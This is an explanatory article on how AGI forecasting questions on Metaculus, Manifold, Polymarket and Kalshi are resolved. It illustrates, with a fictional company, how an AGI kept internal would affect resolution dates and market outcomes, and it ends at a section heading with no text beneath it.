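# Forecasting questions about AGI, and whether an AGI kept inside a company would count

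## How a forecasting question about AGI is settled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. Much of the public forecasting of when it will arrive happens on the websites Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi. Each site collects its users' numerical forecasts on questions about AGI and publishes the combined result. People quote these results as estimates of when AGI will exist.

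Each number is a forecast of how one particular question will resolve under rules written in advance. Most of those rules depend on something public, such as a description, an announcement or a release. A company could build AGI and use it only in-house ("internal AGI"), and the question could stay open for months while the system was already in use. How much that matters depends on what the platforms ask their users to do, who decides the outcome, and which date is recorded.

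### Points, play money and dollars

Metaculus, founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, describes itself as a prediction aggregator, not a prediction market. Instead of trading, users enter a probability or, for a question about a date, a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and scores each forecaster once the answer is known.

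The score is based on the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who thinks an event is 80% likely. Entering 80% gains them 68 points if it happens and loses them 132 if it doesn't, for an average of +28. Entering 90% would gain 85 or lose 232, for an average of about +22. Exaggerating lowers the average score, so forecasters do best by entering what they believe. For date questions, the score uses the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the date Metaculus records. The score therefore depends on that date, even if the forecaster had some other milestone in mind.

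Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. New users start with 1,000 units of "mana", which they can't convert to cash. Anyone can write a question on Manifold and open it for betting. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. A winning share on Polymarket pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing. Contracts on Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, normally pay out the same way.

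### Reading a price and a median

Suppose a share pays $1 if the answer is yes. Someone who thinks the chance of yes is 60% expects to make an average of 10 cents on each share bought at 50 cents. Such people buy, and the price rises until traders no longer expect a profit. This is why people read a price of 75 cents as a 75% chance. The price is a rougher estimate when the deadline is distant, because a buyer's money may be tied up for years before the market pays.

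Manifold explains that a market at 75% means traders see a 75% chance that the market will resolve YES. People usually don't need to distinguish this from the chance that the event happens, but the two could differ greatly if an AGI were kept secret.

A market with a deadline gives a single probability, the chance of a yes by that day, while a Metaculus date question gives a distribution over dates, which the site summarizes by its median and quartiles. By 26 October 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast on the Metaculus question on the first general AI system. Their combined forecast that day gave a 25% chance of a date before 26 March 2028 (the lower quartile), a 50% chance of a date before 8 November 2030 (the median), and a 25% chance of a date after October 2036 (the upper quartile). The later half of the distribution is much more spread out, with nearly six years between the median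 and the upper quartile, compared with a little over two and a half between the lower quartile and the median. The summary "Metaculus predicts AGI in 2030" gives only the year of the median and omits the rest of the distribution.

A companion question on Metaculus sets a lower bar, a "weakly general" system. On the same day, its median was 3 September 2027, and its quartiles were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The lower quartile was already a month in the past, so the forecasters as a group gave about a one-in-four chance that the date Metaculus will eventually record had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their old forecasts. Some may also believe that a qualifying system already exists and that the question has not yet been resolved. The three dates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

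### Why anyone writes the criteria down

Two people can watch the same AI system and disagree about whether it is AGI, which would leave a bet between them unsettled. Forecasting platforms address this with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how and when a question is settled. Metaculus compares these rules to a legal contract and wants readers to be able to agree, both before and after the event, on whether the outcome fits the question. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?", and it suggests asking instead what the country's score will be in a named report on political freedom for the year 2050.

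When an AGI question uses a list of tests in place of general intelligence, it becomes easy to settle but much narrower than the question somebody wanted to ask. Whoever rules on the question also has to be able to check the evidence, which favours public evidence. Metaculus' *Question writing* guide describes a policy of rejecting any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work. Nobody outside a company can establish what its unreleased model can do in that time.

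Small differences in wording can cause the same event to be settled differently. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, describes a case from the February 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, where the rapper Cardi B danced and seemed to mouth some lyrics. Both exchanges had markets on whether she would perform. Kalshi, whose rules excluded dancing in the background, found the outcome ambiguous and paid YES holders 26 cents on the dollar. Polymarket, whose rules relied partly on credible media reports, paid them the full dollar. Polymarket tells traders to read the rules before they trade, because a market's title only describes the question and the rules determine the result.

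A carefully drafted question can still be annulled. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 8% of Metaculus questions are. The researchers also had an expert check 100 questions written by their own software. Three needed annulling, all because the data source for the answer was unavailable. Those were ordinary questions with deadlines a few months away. An AGI question may have to stay open for a decade, and the organisation holding the answer may prefer not to share it.

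### Who makes the ruling

Only administrators can resolve a question on Metaculus. For a few questions that Metaculus thinks could rank in the top 1% by impact, it appoints a Resolution Council of one or more named people who decide how the question resolves. Metaculus can also correct a resolution that turns out to be wrong.

Metaculus has two ways to end a question without deciding the answer, and both are relevant to secrecy. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, including when the available material lacks the information they need. They annul it when the facts are clear but the question no longer works, for instance because an unstated assumption proved false. One common assumption Metaculus lists is that an organisation will provide information about an event. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

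On Manifold, the person who created a market decides how it resolves and may use their own judgement. Moderators can correct a ruling that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria. If the creator's reading is even weakly defensible, moderators may comment on it but not overturn it. Creators also sometimes disappear, which is a real possibility for a market that runs into the 2030s. If that happens and it is unclear how to apply the criteria, three moderators must all agree on an interpretation. Otherwise, they cancel the market and traders get their mana back.

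On Polymarket the process starts with a member of the public:

1. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong, or merely too early, loses it.
2. Others have two hours to dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market resolves.
3. A dispute triggers a second proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to a vote among holders of the token of UMA, an outside service that Polymarket uses for rulings.

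A disputed market takes four to six days in all, including one or two days of debate before the vote. Polymarket can add a clarification along the way, as long as it doesn't change the question's basic intent. According to Shepstone, about 98.5% of markets never go to a vote. Votes are weighted by tokens held. On the separate US version of the site, Polymarket's own markets team decides.

Kalshi's staff settle each contract using a source that the contract names in advance. Kalshi's *Market FAQs* warn that settlement may have to wait for that source to publish. In unclear cases, the exchange can refer the decision to a board committee called the Outcome Review Committee. Under the rulebook that Kalshi filed with its regulator in November 2024, the committee rules within 24 hours and its decision is final. If nobody can determine the outcome, Kalshi may pay both sides based on the last traded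 price, so a contract last traded at 10 cents would pay its holder 10 cents. The same rulebook bars anyone with access to material non-public information about a contract's subject from trading it, which would cover an engineer who knew that her employer had built AGI.

### Five dates and one imagined company

For a system that is first kept inside a company, "when AGI arrives" can mean any of five dates: the day the system first meets the criteria, the day word of it leaks, the day the developer describes it, the day outsiders can use it, and the day a forecasting platform rules on the question. The following example, with a fictional company and system, separates these dates. "Criteria" here means the abilities a question requires, excluding any requirement that the system be public.

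| Date | What happens | Days since the system met the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | The company's system meets every criterion. Only the company uses it. | 0 |
| 1 December 2028 | A newspaper reports the system, citing unnamed staff. | 61 |
| 1 February 2029 | The company publishes a paper with the results. The word "AGI" does not appear in it. | 123 |
| 1 May 2029 | The company releases the system to outside users. | 212 |
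| 1 July 2029 | The platform makes its ruling. | 273 |

The paper of 1 February is the disclosure, meaning the first public description of the system and its abilities, whether or not anyone outside the company can try it. The disclosure gap is the 123 days from the day the system met the criteria to the paper's publication. The newspaper story appears during this gap. The public learns from it that such a system may exist, but an anonymous report is weak evidence of test results, and a platform could reasonably wait for more evidence.

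Other details in the case matter because questions differ in what they require. Some markets depend on whether someone declares that AGI exists (announcement markets), and a paper that avoids the word may not settle them. A market that requires public access can't resolve yes before May. The gap also includes New Year, so a market with a deadline of 31 December 2028 closes when the system exists and a newspaper has reported it, but the company has published nothing.

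Of the five dates, the date of the ruling is the easiest to misunderstand, because it may differ from the resolution date on record. When a Metaculus question asks when something will happen, forecasters predict when the criteria will be met, but Metaculus may rule later, once the evidence is conclusive. In a ruling on 1 July 2029, it could therefore record an earlier resolution date, which would depend on whether the criteria require the event to be public. Yes-or-no markets record no such date. They resolve according to whether the qualifying event happened before the deadline, however long people argue about it afterwards.

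Kalshi cautions that a market may stay open for trading after its payout conditions are met, while the exchange waits for its source. On Manifold, a market can close, which stops the betting, some time before its creator resolves it. A closed market can also reopen with a later closing date.

This leaves two separate worries about internal AGI. The first is that questions resolve late. A platform might record February or May 2029, or pay out in July, for a system that had been running since October 2028. The second is that people misread the forecast. Even if forecasters predicted the disclosure date exactly and the platform applied its rules correctly, a reader who took the published median as the date AGI first existed would be off by 123 days.

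## What counts on Metaculus, and from which date

Metaculus question 3479 asks when a "weakly general" AI system will first be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and question 5121 asks the same about a "general" AI system. Because the announcement is part of the event, neither question asks for the day the system first worked.

### The tests for a "weakly general" system

Question 3479 is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which its author, a Metaculus user, opened on 18 January of that year. A March 2023 copy of the rules, under the name of Our World in Data, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), lists four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass:

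- The system reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges converse with people and a machine and try to pick out the machine. The standard is that of the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for text-only conversation.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas or a comparable dataset. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big."
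- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system must do all of this, because the author wanted to exclude a bundle of specialist programs. In the rules' examples, a unified system could explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name objects on the screen while it plays.

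Question 3479 probably remains open because of conditions other than school mathematics. One trader bet NO on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market tied to the question, because of the Atari game and the unified-system condition. A company has little commercial reason to run an Atari test, so a system might be able to pass it long before anyone tries.

In the 2023 copy, the SAT test also requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders with full use of a model could check its score, but they would need the developer's word or records to know what the training data contained.

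### The tests for a "general" system

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, opened question 5121 on 23 August 2020. It appears on the site as Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). This time the tests need only be ones that at least some humans can complete. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that mirrors the question, reproduces the rules in full:

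- The system reliably passes a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio. The judges ask difficult questions, chosen to favour the human participants, and try to unmask the machine.
- Connected to suitable robotic hardware and given instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on a set of questions across many fields of expertise, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled.
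- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, another benchmark from Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. Only its best single answer to each problem counts.

The unified-system condition applies here too. A single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the model car task. Metaculus administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

The rules have changed while the question has been open. The version on Manifold requires a 90% average on the Hendrycks set and at least 75% in every subject. The copy of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* stored on 26 February 2026 requires only the 90% average. Forecasts from before and after the edit therefore refer to slightly different targets.

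In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge that Metaculus' criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI, so they expect forecasts on such platforms to be earlier than those in expert surveys. The model car requirement may have the opposite effect. A system that could do every desk job in a company might still fail question 5121 if it couldn't control a robot. If it could control one but nobody had connected it to one, it might still count, because the test concerns what the system can do "when equipped with appropriate actuators".

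### Three routes to an answer

Question 5121 settles by whichever of three things happens first:

1. Someone directly demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria.
2. The developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them.
3. A committee of Barnett and two AI experts of his choosing decides by majority vote.

The second route therefore doesn't require a public demonstration. A company could keep outsiders from using its system and simply say that the system can pass the four tests. The company might not even need to have run every test, although a claim that the system can build model cars would be less credible if it had never built one.

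Question 3479 also accepts a demonstration or a developers' statement, but its committee votes only if people dispute whether a system qualifies. On 5121, the vote is a separate way for a system to qualify, which could help if the evidence is strong but nobody runs the exact tests.

For both questions, Metaculus records the first day on which someone publicly describes the system and its capabilities in "a talk, press release, paper, or other report available to the general public". If a company publishes a paper in March and gives a demonstration in June that convinces everyone, the answer is the date of the paper.

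Under the date rule, even if a company privately showed its system to the committee of Barnett and two experts and they voted that it qualified, there would be no date to record until a public description appeared. Metaculus' notice of the vote might serve as that description.

It is less clear how complete the description has to be. A press release might cover the system's exam and programming results months before a paper covers the conversation test and the model car. If "its capabilities" is read strictly to mean all of them, the paper's date counts. A looser reading would allow the press release's date, because the release describes the system and some of what it can do. The answer could therefore shift by months even if the company isn't hiding anything.

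### The imagined company under these rules

The fictional company in the earlier example had a qualifying system on 1 October 2028, published its results in a paper on 1 February 2029 and released the system in May. The straightforward answer to either question is 1 February 2029, even though the paper avoids the word "AGI" and outsiders couldn't yet use the system.

The newspaper story of 1 December 2028 would be unlikely to settle the question when it appeared, because an article citing unnamed staff is not a demonstration and is hardly a "confident credible statement" by the developers. The committee for question 5121 could in theory vote based on the article, but it would have little evidence.

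Once the February paper has established that the system qualifies, Metaculus has to find the earliest public description of it. The rules don't mention leaks, but the 1 December newspaper article is a report available to the general public. That date fits the wording better if the article described in some detail what the system could do, but the date should stay at 1 February if the article said only that the company had built something extraordinary. The choice moves the answer by 62 days.

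The recorded date would be that of the first public description, and no reading makes it 1 October, even if the company later published logs proving that the system met every criterion that day. If nobody ever disclosed the system, it would have no effect on either question. Question 5121 stays open until 24 December 2199, so another developer's system would probably settle it first.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts of AGI often treat as one: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; people then use it widely; and later it measurably changes society. The Metaculus date can fall anywhere between the first two. It is close to the date the capability first existed if the company publishes at once, and close to the start of wide use if the company says nothing until launch day.

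### The same wording in a tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts made and debated forecasts. One question asked when a unified system meeting four criteria would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". Rose Hadshar lists the criteria in her write-up, with the institute, of the results on AI timelines. Three closely match those of question 5121: the two-hour Turing test, questions across many fields, and APPS. The fourth is the *Montezuma's Revenge* test from question 3479, which replaces the model-car test in 5121.

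An AGI known only inside a company would therefore not have counted in the tournament either. "Publicly known of" is perhaps a little broader than "publicly announced", since a leak can make a system publicly known without an announcement.

The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On 31 October 2022, the last day for updating tournament forecasts, the Metaculus median for question 5121 was 2040. Both tournament groups gave later dates than the Metaculus crowd, even though their question didn't require robotics.

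These tests appear to be far from what many people mean by AGI. In the tournament, superforecasters gave even odds that a system would pass the four tests by 2060. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave a 13% probability that by 2070 there would be cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. The comparison is rough, because 78 superforecasters answered the survey question and only 32 to 34 had forecast the date, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy. Still, the difference is too large to be explained by secrecy or by a few months' delay in announcing a system.

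### How the forecasts have moved

According to Sarma and colleagues, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI in 2020 was about 2070. The table shows later medians for both questions, where both are available.

| Date of the forecast | Median for 3479 ("weakly general") | Median for 5121 ("general") |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
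| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The median for question 5121 has moved both later and earlier. When 1,499 people had forecast, it was 4 April 2030. By late October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters, it had moved more than three years later. It was still in 2033 the following February, when 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reported a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. By October 2026 it had moved about two and a half years earlier.

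The median for 3479 moved much less, by about six weeks between late October 2025 and October 2026. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a lower quartile of 28 December 2025, which passed without a resolution. The lower quartile shown in October 2026 was also a date that had already passed.

Secret systems aren't a valid reason to put probability on past dates, because a later ruling can set a past date only if the public could already read or hear a description of the system by then. Someone who thinks a company is hiding a qualifying system should therefore forecast the future date when they expect it to be disclosed.

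Metaculus also lets users list "key factors" that might move the date. The February 2026 copy of question 5121 shows eight at the top of the page, including a war over Taiwan, strong US regulation, a collapse in funding and delays in connecting to the power grid. None of them concerns a company keeping its system to itself, though this is weak evidence about what some 1,800 people had in mind.

### A forecast of the delay itself

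One Metaculus question does ask about the time before the public finds out. Question 7252, by the user uganda, is titled *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*. It asks how many hours earlier historians will by then agree that the system "came online". Its tags include the Manhattan Project and the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which suggests that the author was comparing AGI to the atomic bomb. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and told the public on 6 August, about 500 hours later, though the project had been secret for years.

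| | Autumn 2024 | Late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 60 | 65 |
| Lower quartile | 221 hours (9 days) | 254 hours (11 days) |
| Median | 1,207 hours (50 days) | 1,334 hours (56 days) |
| Upper quartile | 5,321 hours (222 days) | 5,621 hours (234 days) |

The newer figures come from the list of similar questions beside Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020). They are a little higher than the older ones, but only five people had joined in about a year.

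The forecast was spread widely, and in autumn 2024 it also included a 16.8% chance of a delay of more than 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The scale stops there, so the forecast doesn't distinguish a delay of 15 months from one of ten years. A government project could lead to a very long delay. On a separate question, Metaculus showed an 11% chance that the group to develop the first AGI would be part of a government project.

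This question's starting point is less precisely defined than that of question 5121. Historians would have to agree on which system was the first AGI, and "came online" might mean the end of training or the first day of regular use. The end point, "publicly known", is also imprecise. For the imagined company, the delay would be 1,464 hours if the newspaper story made the system publicly known, or 2,952 hours if it became publicly known only with the paper. Both delays are longer than the median forecast.

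The 50-year wait is a serious weakness. If AGI became publicly known in 2030, Metaculus would score the forecasts in 2080, when many of the forecasters would be dead and the site might no longer exist. Someone who discounts future rewards at 5% a year values a point received in 50 years at about 9% of a point today. Forecasters would still do best by giving their honest estimates, because discounting every possible reward by the same proportion doesn't change which forecast has the best average score. But they would have less reason to spend an evening on research instead of entering the first plausible number.

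Forecasters on question 7252 can't learn from their mistakes for half a century, whereas someone who forecasts monthly inflation soon discovers whether their estimates run too high. Metaculus forecasters don't have money tied up until the question resolves, as traders would, but they have to wait just as long for their points. The delay probably helps explain why 7252 had drawn 65 forecasters by late 2025, when 5121 had about 1,800.

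## Which Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi markets an undisclosed AGI would settle

Metaculus dates AGI from its first public description, but Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi have no common rule. Depending on who wrote it, a market may settle when a system exists, when someone announces it, when customers can use it, or when a company says it has AGI. The imagined company's system, which works from October 2028 but is first described in a paper in February 2029, would settle some of these markets and might never settle others.

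### Markets on whether a system exists

The countdown clock on Manifold's AI page draws on the market *AGI When?*, where traders predict the first year in which a system "exists" that could pass a demanding, adversarial Turing test. The wording doesn't require anyone to announce the system or, strictly speaking, to test it. The description gives two models for the test: a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett and a Long Bets wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

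A literal reading of the rule gives 2028 as the answer for the imagined company. Suspecting a secret system is a good reason to put probability on past dates in this market, though not on Metaculus. Someone who believes in January 2029 that a company is hiding such a system would have reason to buy shares in the 2028 answer, which will probably be cheap by then, and wait for proof.

The proof may take a long time to arrive. One trader asked when the tests would take place, and another replied that none seemed to be planned. A third thought Long Bets would hold one in 2029. If the imagined company entered its system and passed, the test would show what the system could do in 2029, but Manifold would still need the February paper or the company's records to establish that it had the same ability in 2028. Traders also discussed an experiment in which participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the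 human 73% of the time. Those conversations lasted five minutes, and the traders expected a high-quality test to take hours.

A system could also fail a Turing test for a reason unrelated to intelligence. Several traders pointed out that developers train their models not to deceive people, while the test rewards deception. It is arguable whether a system that could imitate a person, but won't, is "capable of passing".

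The market's headline figure is also easy to misread. One trader noticed that it was 2031 even though the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. Manifold was showing the mean year, which was later because of small probabilities on the 2030s and 2040s.

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter *AGI Friday*, wanted a market that no technicality could settle. His Manifold market, *In what year will we have AGI?*, uses the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could use in place of someone who works entirely through a computer. Under his rules, the AGI doesn't have to be publicly available, but he won't simply believe a company's claims and will "err on the side of disbelieving".

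The imagined company's paper might therefore not persuade him, and he could wait until outsiders had used the system in May 2029. He could then conclude that it had existed since October 2028 and choose that year. Two of his other remarks suggest he might choose 2029 instead. He wants it to "commonly make sense" to use an AI instead of hiring a person, which is hard to establish when only one company has the system. He was also inclined not to count an AI that could qualify in principle until someone had packaged it into a form that met the criteria.

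Reeves bets in this market himself. He has promised to explain his reasoning, hear objections and, if necessary, let someone else make the final decision.

### Markets that need an announcement or a release

The Manifold user RemNi wrote a series of yearly markets with deadlines running into the late 2040s. Each, including *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, resolves YES if AGI is "created and publicly announced" before its deadline.

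The imagined company creates its system in 2028 and announces it in 2029, so the "before 2029" market resolves NO and the "before 2030" market resolves YES. The paper doesn't call the system AGI, but the rule requires only an announcement of the system, and whoever resolves the market can judge from the paper whether the system qualifies. The newspaper story of December 2028 appeared before the earlier deadline, but it was based on unnamed staff, so it hardly counts as a public announcement.

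RemNi later deleted the account, leaving nobody to explain what the rules meant. Reeves asked whether the series should mirror *AGI When?*. Some traders objected that RemNi's description requires a system that can learn quickly and from experience, which a Turing test might not show. Another warned that traders would end up betting on whether anybody ran the test. One expected a market based on a test of deception to resolve "a year or two late", because the first AGIs would come from companies trying to stop their models from deceiving people.

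The traders were arguing about what counts as intelligence, but the proposal would also have removed the words "publicly announced", which determine whether a secret AGI counts. Under the rules of *AGI When?*, a system that existed in October 2028 counts for 2028, so the "before 2029" market would change from NO to YES.

*By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, a Manifold market by a trader called AdamK, excludes secret systems because it requires a system that is "accessible to customers external to the AI developer". The system must also score above 95% on a definition of AGI that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, which compares an AI with a well-educated adult. The score is the average of ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, working memory and speed, so a system that completely lacked one of them could score at most 90%. Hendrycks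 and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 58%.

Either they or a credible third party must judge the score, and someone must announce it within six months of the release. The imagined company releases its system on 1 May 2029, so the deadline would be 1 November. If the evaluators took until December, the release wouldn't count, even if everyone accepted the score. AdamK explained that "by" a year means before it starts, so a release in May 2029 gives NO for 2029 and YES for 2030.

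When only 11 people had traded, the market showed a 30% chance for 2029, 44% for 2030 and 70% for 2035.

### Markets on what a company says

Markets that settle on a company's announcement don't require anyone to test the system. Polymarket's market on OpenAI asks whether the company or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" by the end of 2026. ClearMarket, a site that tracks prediction markets, gives the rules in *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). The price was 12% on 3 June 2026.

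Under the rules, the primary source is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". ClearMarket gives the rules a C for clarity, partly because they don't cover conflicts between the sources. "Primary" suggests that OpenAI's statements come first, but that doesn't help much if those statements are ambiguous. ClearMarket also lists the market as one in which only approved users may propose an outcome, a restriction on Polymarket's usual process.

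Kalshi's market on OpenAI resolves to Yes if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare. OpenAI is the only source used to resolve the market. In April 2026, the prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

A second Kalshi market covers any company and has much more detailed rules, reproduced in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*. The announcement must be official and must explicitly state that the company has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't qualify, so a paper could report "AGI-level performance on every test" without settling the market. The company must also be a verifiable business. If it is private, at least two of the listed news organisations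 must have covered its finances or corporate profile, which would exclude an obscure start-up seeking attention.

In June 2026 the any-company market gave a 64% chance of such a claim before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. The imagined company's system exists before the first deadline and its customers are using it before the second, but all three contracts could still resolve No if the company never says that it has achieved AGI.

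The most valuable inside information about these markets is a company's publicity plan. Someone who has seen the draft press release knows what the company will call its system, while an engineer who knows that the system works may not. Kalshi's ban on insider trading applies to both people. The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets.

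### A near-announcement in September 2026

OpenAI came close to making the announcement on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account of the briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

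Other coverage left out the hedging, as in the headline of Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

Under Kalshi's any-company rules, this looks like a No. Brockman gave a personal opinion and didn't make it official when invited to. "Welcome to the AGI era" isn't a claim that OpenAI has achieved anything. Polymarket's wording leaves more room for a dispute. A company president speaking at a company briefing is surely an official representative, and a trader holding YES could cite headlines like Constantin's as credible reporting. No is still the better reading, because sharing a belief and leaving the question to users doesn't seem like an announcement. The April and June prices above all predate the briefing.

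A looser rule would have given a different result. Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* was based on a prediction by the journalist Kevin Roose on his podcast, *Hard Fork*. The market counted a claim by "a top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman". If Brockman had said the same thing a year earlier, traders would have had a strong case for YES.

Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI. Roytburg reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) that this was at least his third such declaration. The post wouldn't settle Kalshi's any-company market, because a company has to announce that it has achieved AGI, and Huang was talking about a customer's model.

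The wording can also restrict when a claim must be made. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* counted only a statement made "on release", so one made a month later would not have qualified. Traders put the chance at 9% in July 2025. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, which had 107 forecasters, resolved No.

### Markets aimed at secrecy itself

In September 2023 an anonymous X account called Jimmy Apples posted, without evidence, that AGI had been "achieved internally". The rumour led to the Manifold market *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025 that a major AI lab...*, which resolves YES if it becomes public before 2026 that a major developer believed it had AGI internally before October 2023.

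This market has two deadlines, one for the belief and another for its disclosure. They are 27 months apart, which leaves room for a long period of secrecy, but the market would still resolve NO if the company kept quiet until 2026. A mistaken belief counts, so resolving the market doesn't require deciding whether the system really was AGI.

It isn't obvious whose belief matters. One trader suggested the leadership's, and another agreed that the organisation's official position, in whatever form, would do. A third was buying YES because some people already considered GPT models to be AGI, so a developer using a generous definition might turn out to have believed it had AGI. The price had once reached 32% but had fallen to 5% by April 2025.

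With later deadlines, this is the only kind of market where the newspaper story about the imagined company could matter more than the company's paper. The paper shows what the system can do but not whether the company's leaders think it is AGI. An article quoting staff about the leaders' views might show that.

The other attempt relied on a contract. Under OpenAI's published structure, its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, meaning "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licences and commercial terms would not cover that system. firstuserhere, who created Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?*, saw this as a way to detect a private claim. If OpenAI withheld a particular system from Microsoft because it was AGI, while the partnership otherwise continued, that would count as a "hint"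 and the market would resolve YES.

The idea was clever because withholding a system has commercial consequences, which makes it more informative than a remark in an interview. But one trader objected that executives might invoke the clause just to escape the contract, which would produce a YES without any AGI. The withholding would also take place between two companies, so traders would still need a leak or an announcement to find out about it. Another trader argued more generally that no market can really work if OpenAI "achieve it internally and keep quiet" about it.

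The contract then changed, and by early 2025 traders were citing reports that OpenAI needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Profits are weak evidence of what an unreleased system can do, and OpenAI could have had a qualifying system for years before reaching the target. On Manifold, one trader argued that nobody would have created the market under the new agreement. Another replied that the definition in OpenAI's charter still stood. On that view, a claim of AGI would count whatever OpenAI's profits were, and reaching the profit target would count only if OpenAI also made a claim or took some action under the AGI clause.

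By then firstuserhere had also deleted their account, so traders were betting partly on how a moderator would interpret the rules. The market traded at 30% in November 2024 and 19% in July 2025. The Metaculus question that resolved No covers public claims from that year, so only the vaguer "hint" could still make this market resolve YES.

The AGI agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI ended in April 2026 (Value the Markets, *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*), so it could no longer be used in a new market as evidence of a private claim of AGI.

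### The imagined company in each market

In the table, markets that closed before 2028 keep their original wording but have later deadlines. For markets about OpenAI, the imagined company is OpenAI, which never says it has achieved AGI.

| Market | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, *AGI When?* | A system exists that could pass a hard Turing test | 2028, once there is enough evidence |
| Manifold, Reeves's market | An AI can replace a remote worker; it need not be public | 2028 or 2029, at Reeves's discretion |
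| Manifold, RemNi's yearly markets | Someone creates AGI and publicly announces it | NO for "before 2029", YES for "before 2030" |
| Manifold, AdamK's release market | Outside customers have access, and the system scores above 95% | NO for 2029; YES for 2030 if the score appears by 1 November 2029 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or its representative announces that it has created AGI | No |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | No |
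| Kalshi, any company | A company explicitly and officially says that it has achieved AGI | No |
| Manifold, the "internally" rumour | The public learns that a developer believed it had AGI | YES only if a leak or later account reveals that belief |
| Manifold, the Microsoft contract | OpenAI claims AGI or withholds a system from Microsoft as AGI | NO, because the clause no longer exists |

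## Whether undisclosed AGI makes the forecasts late or misleading

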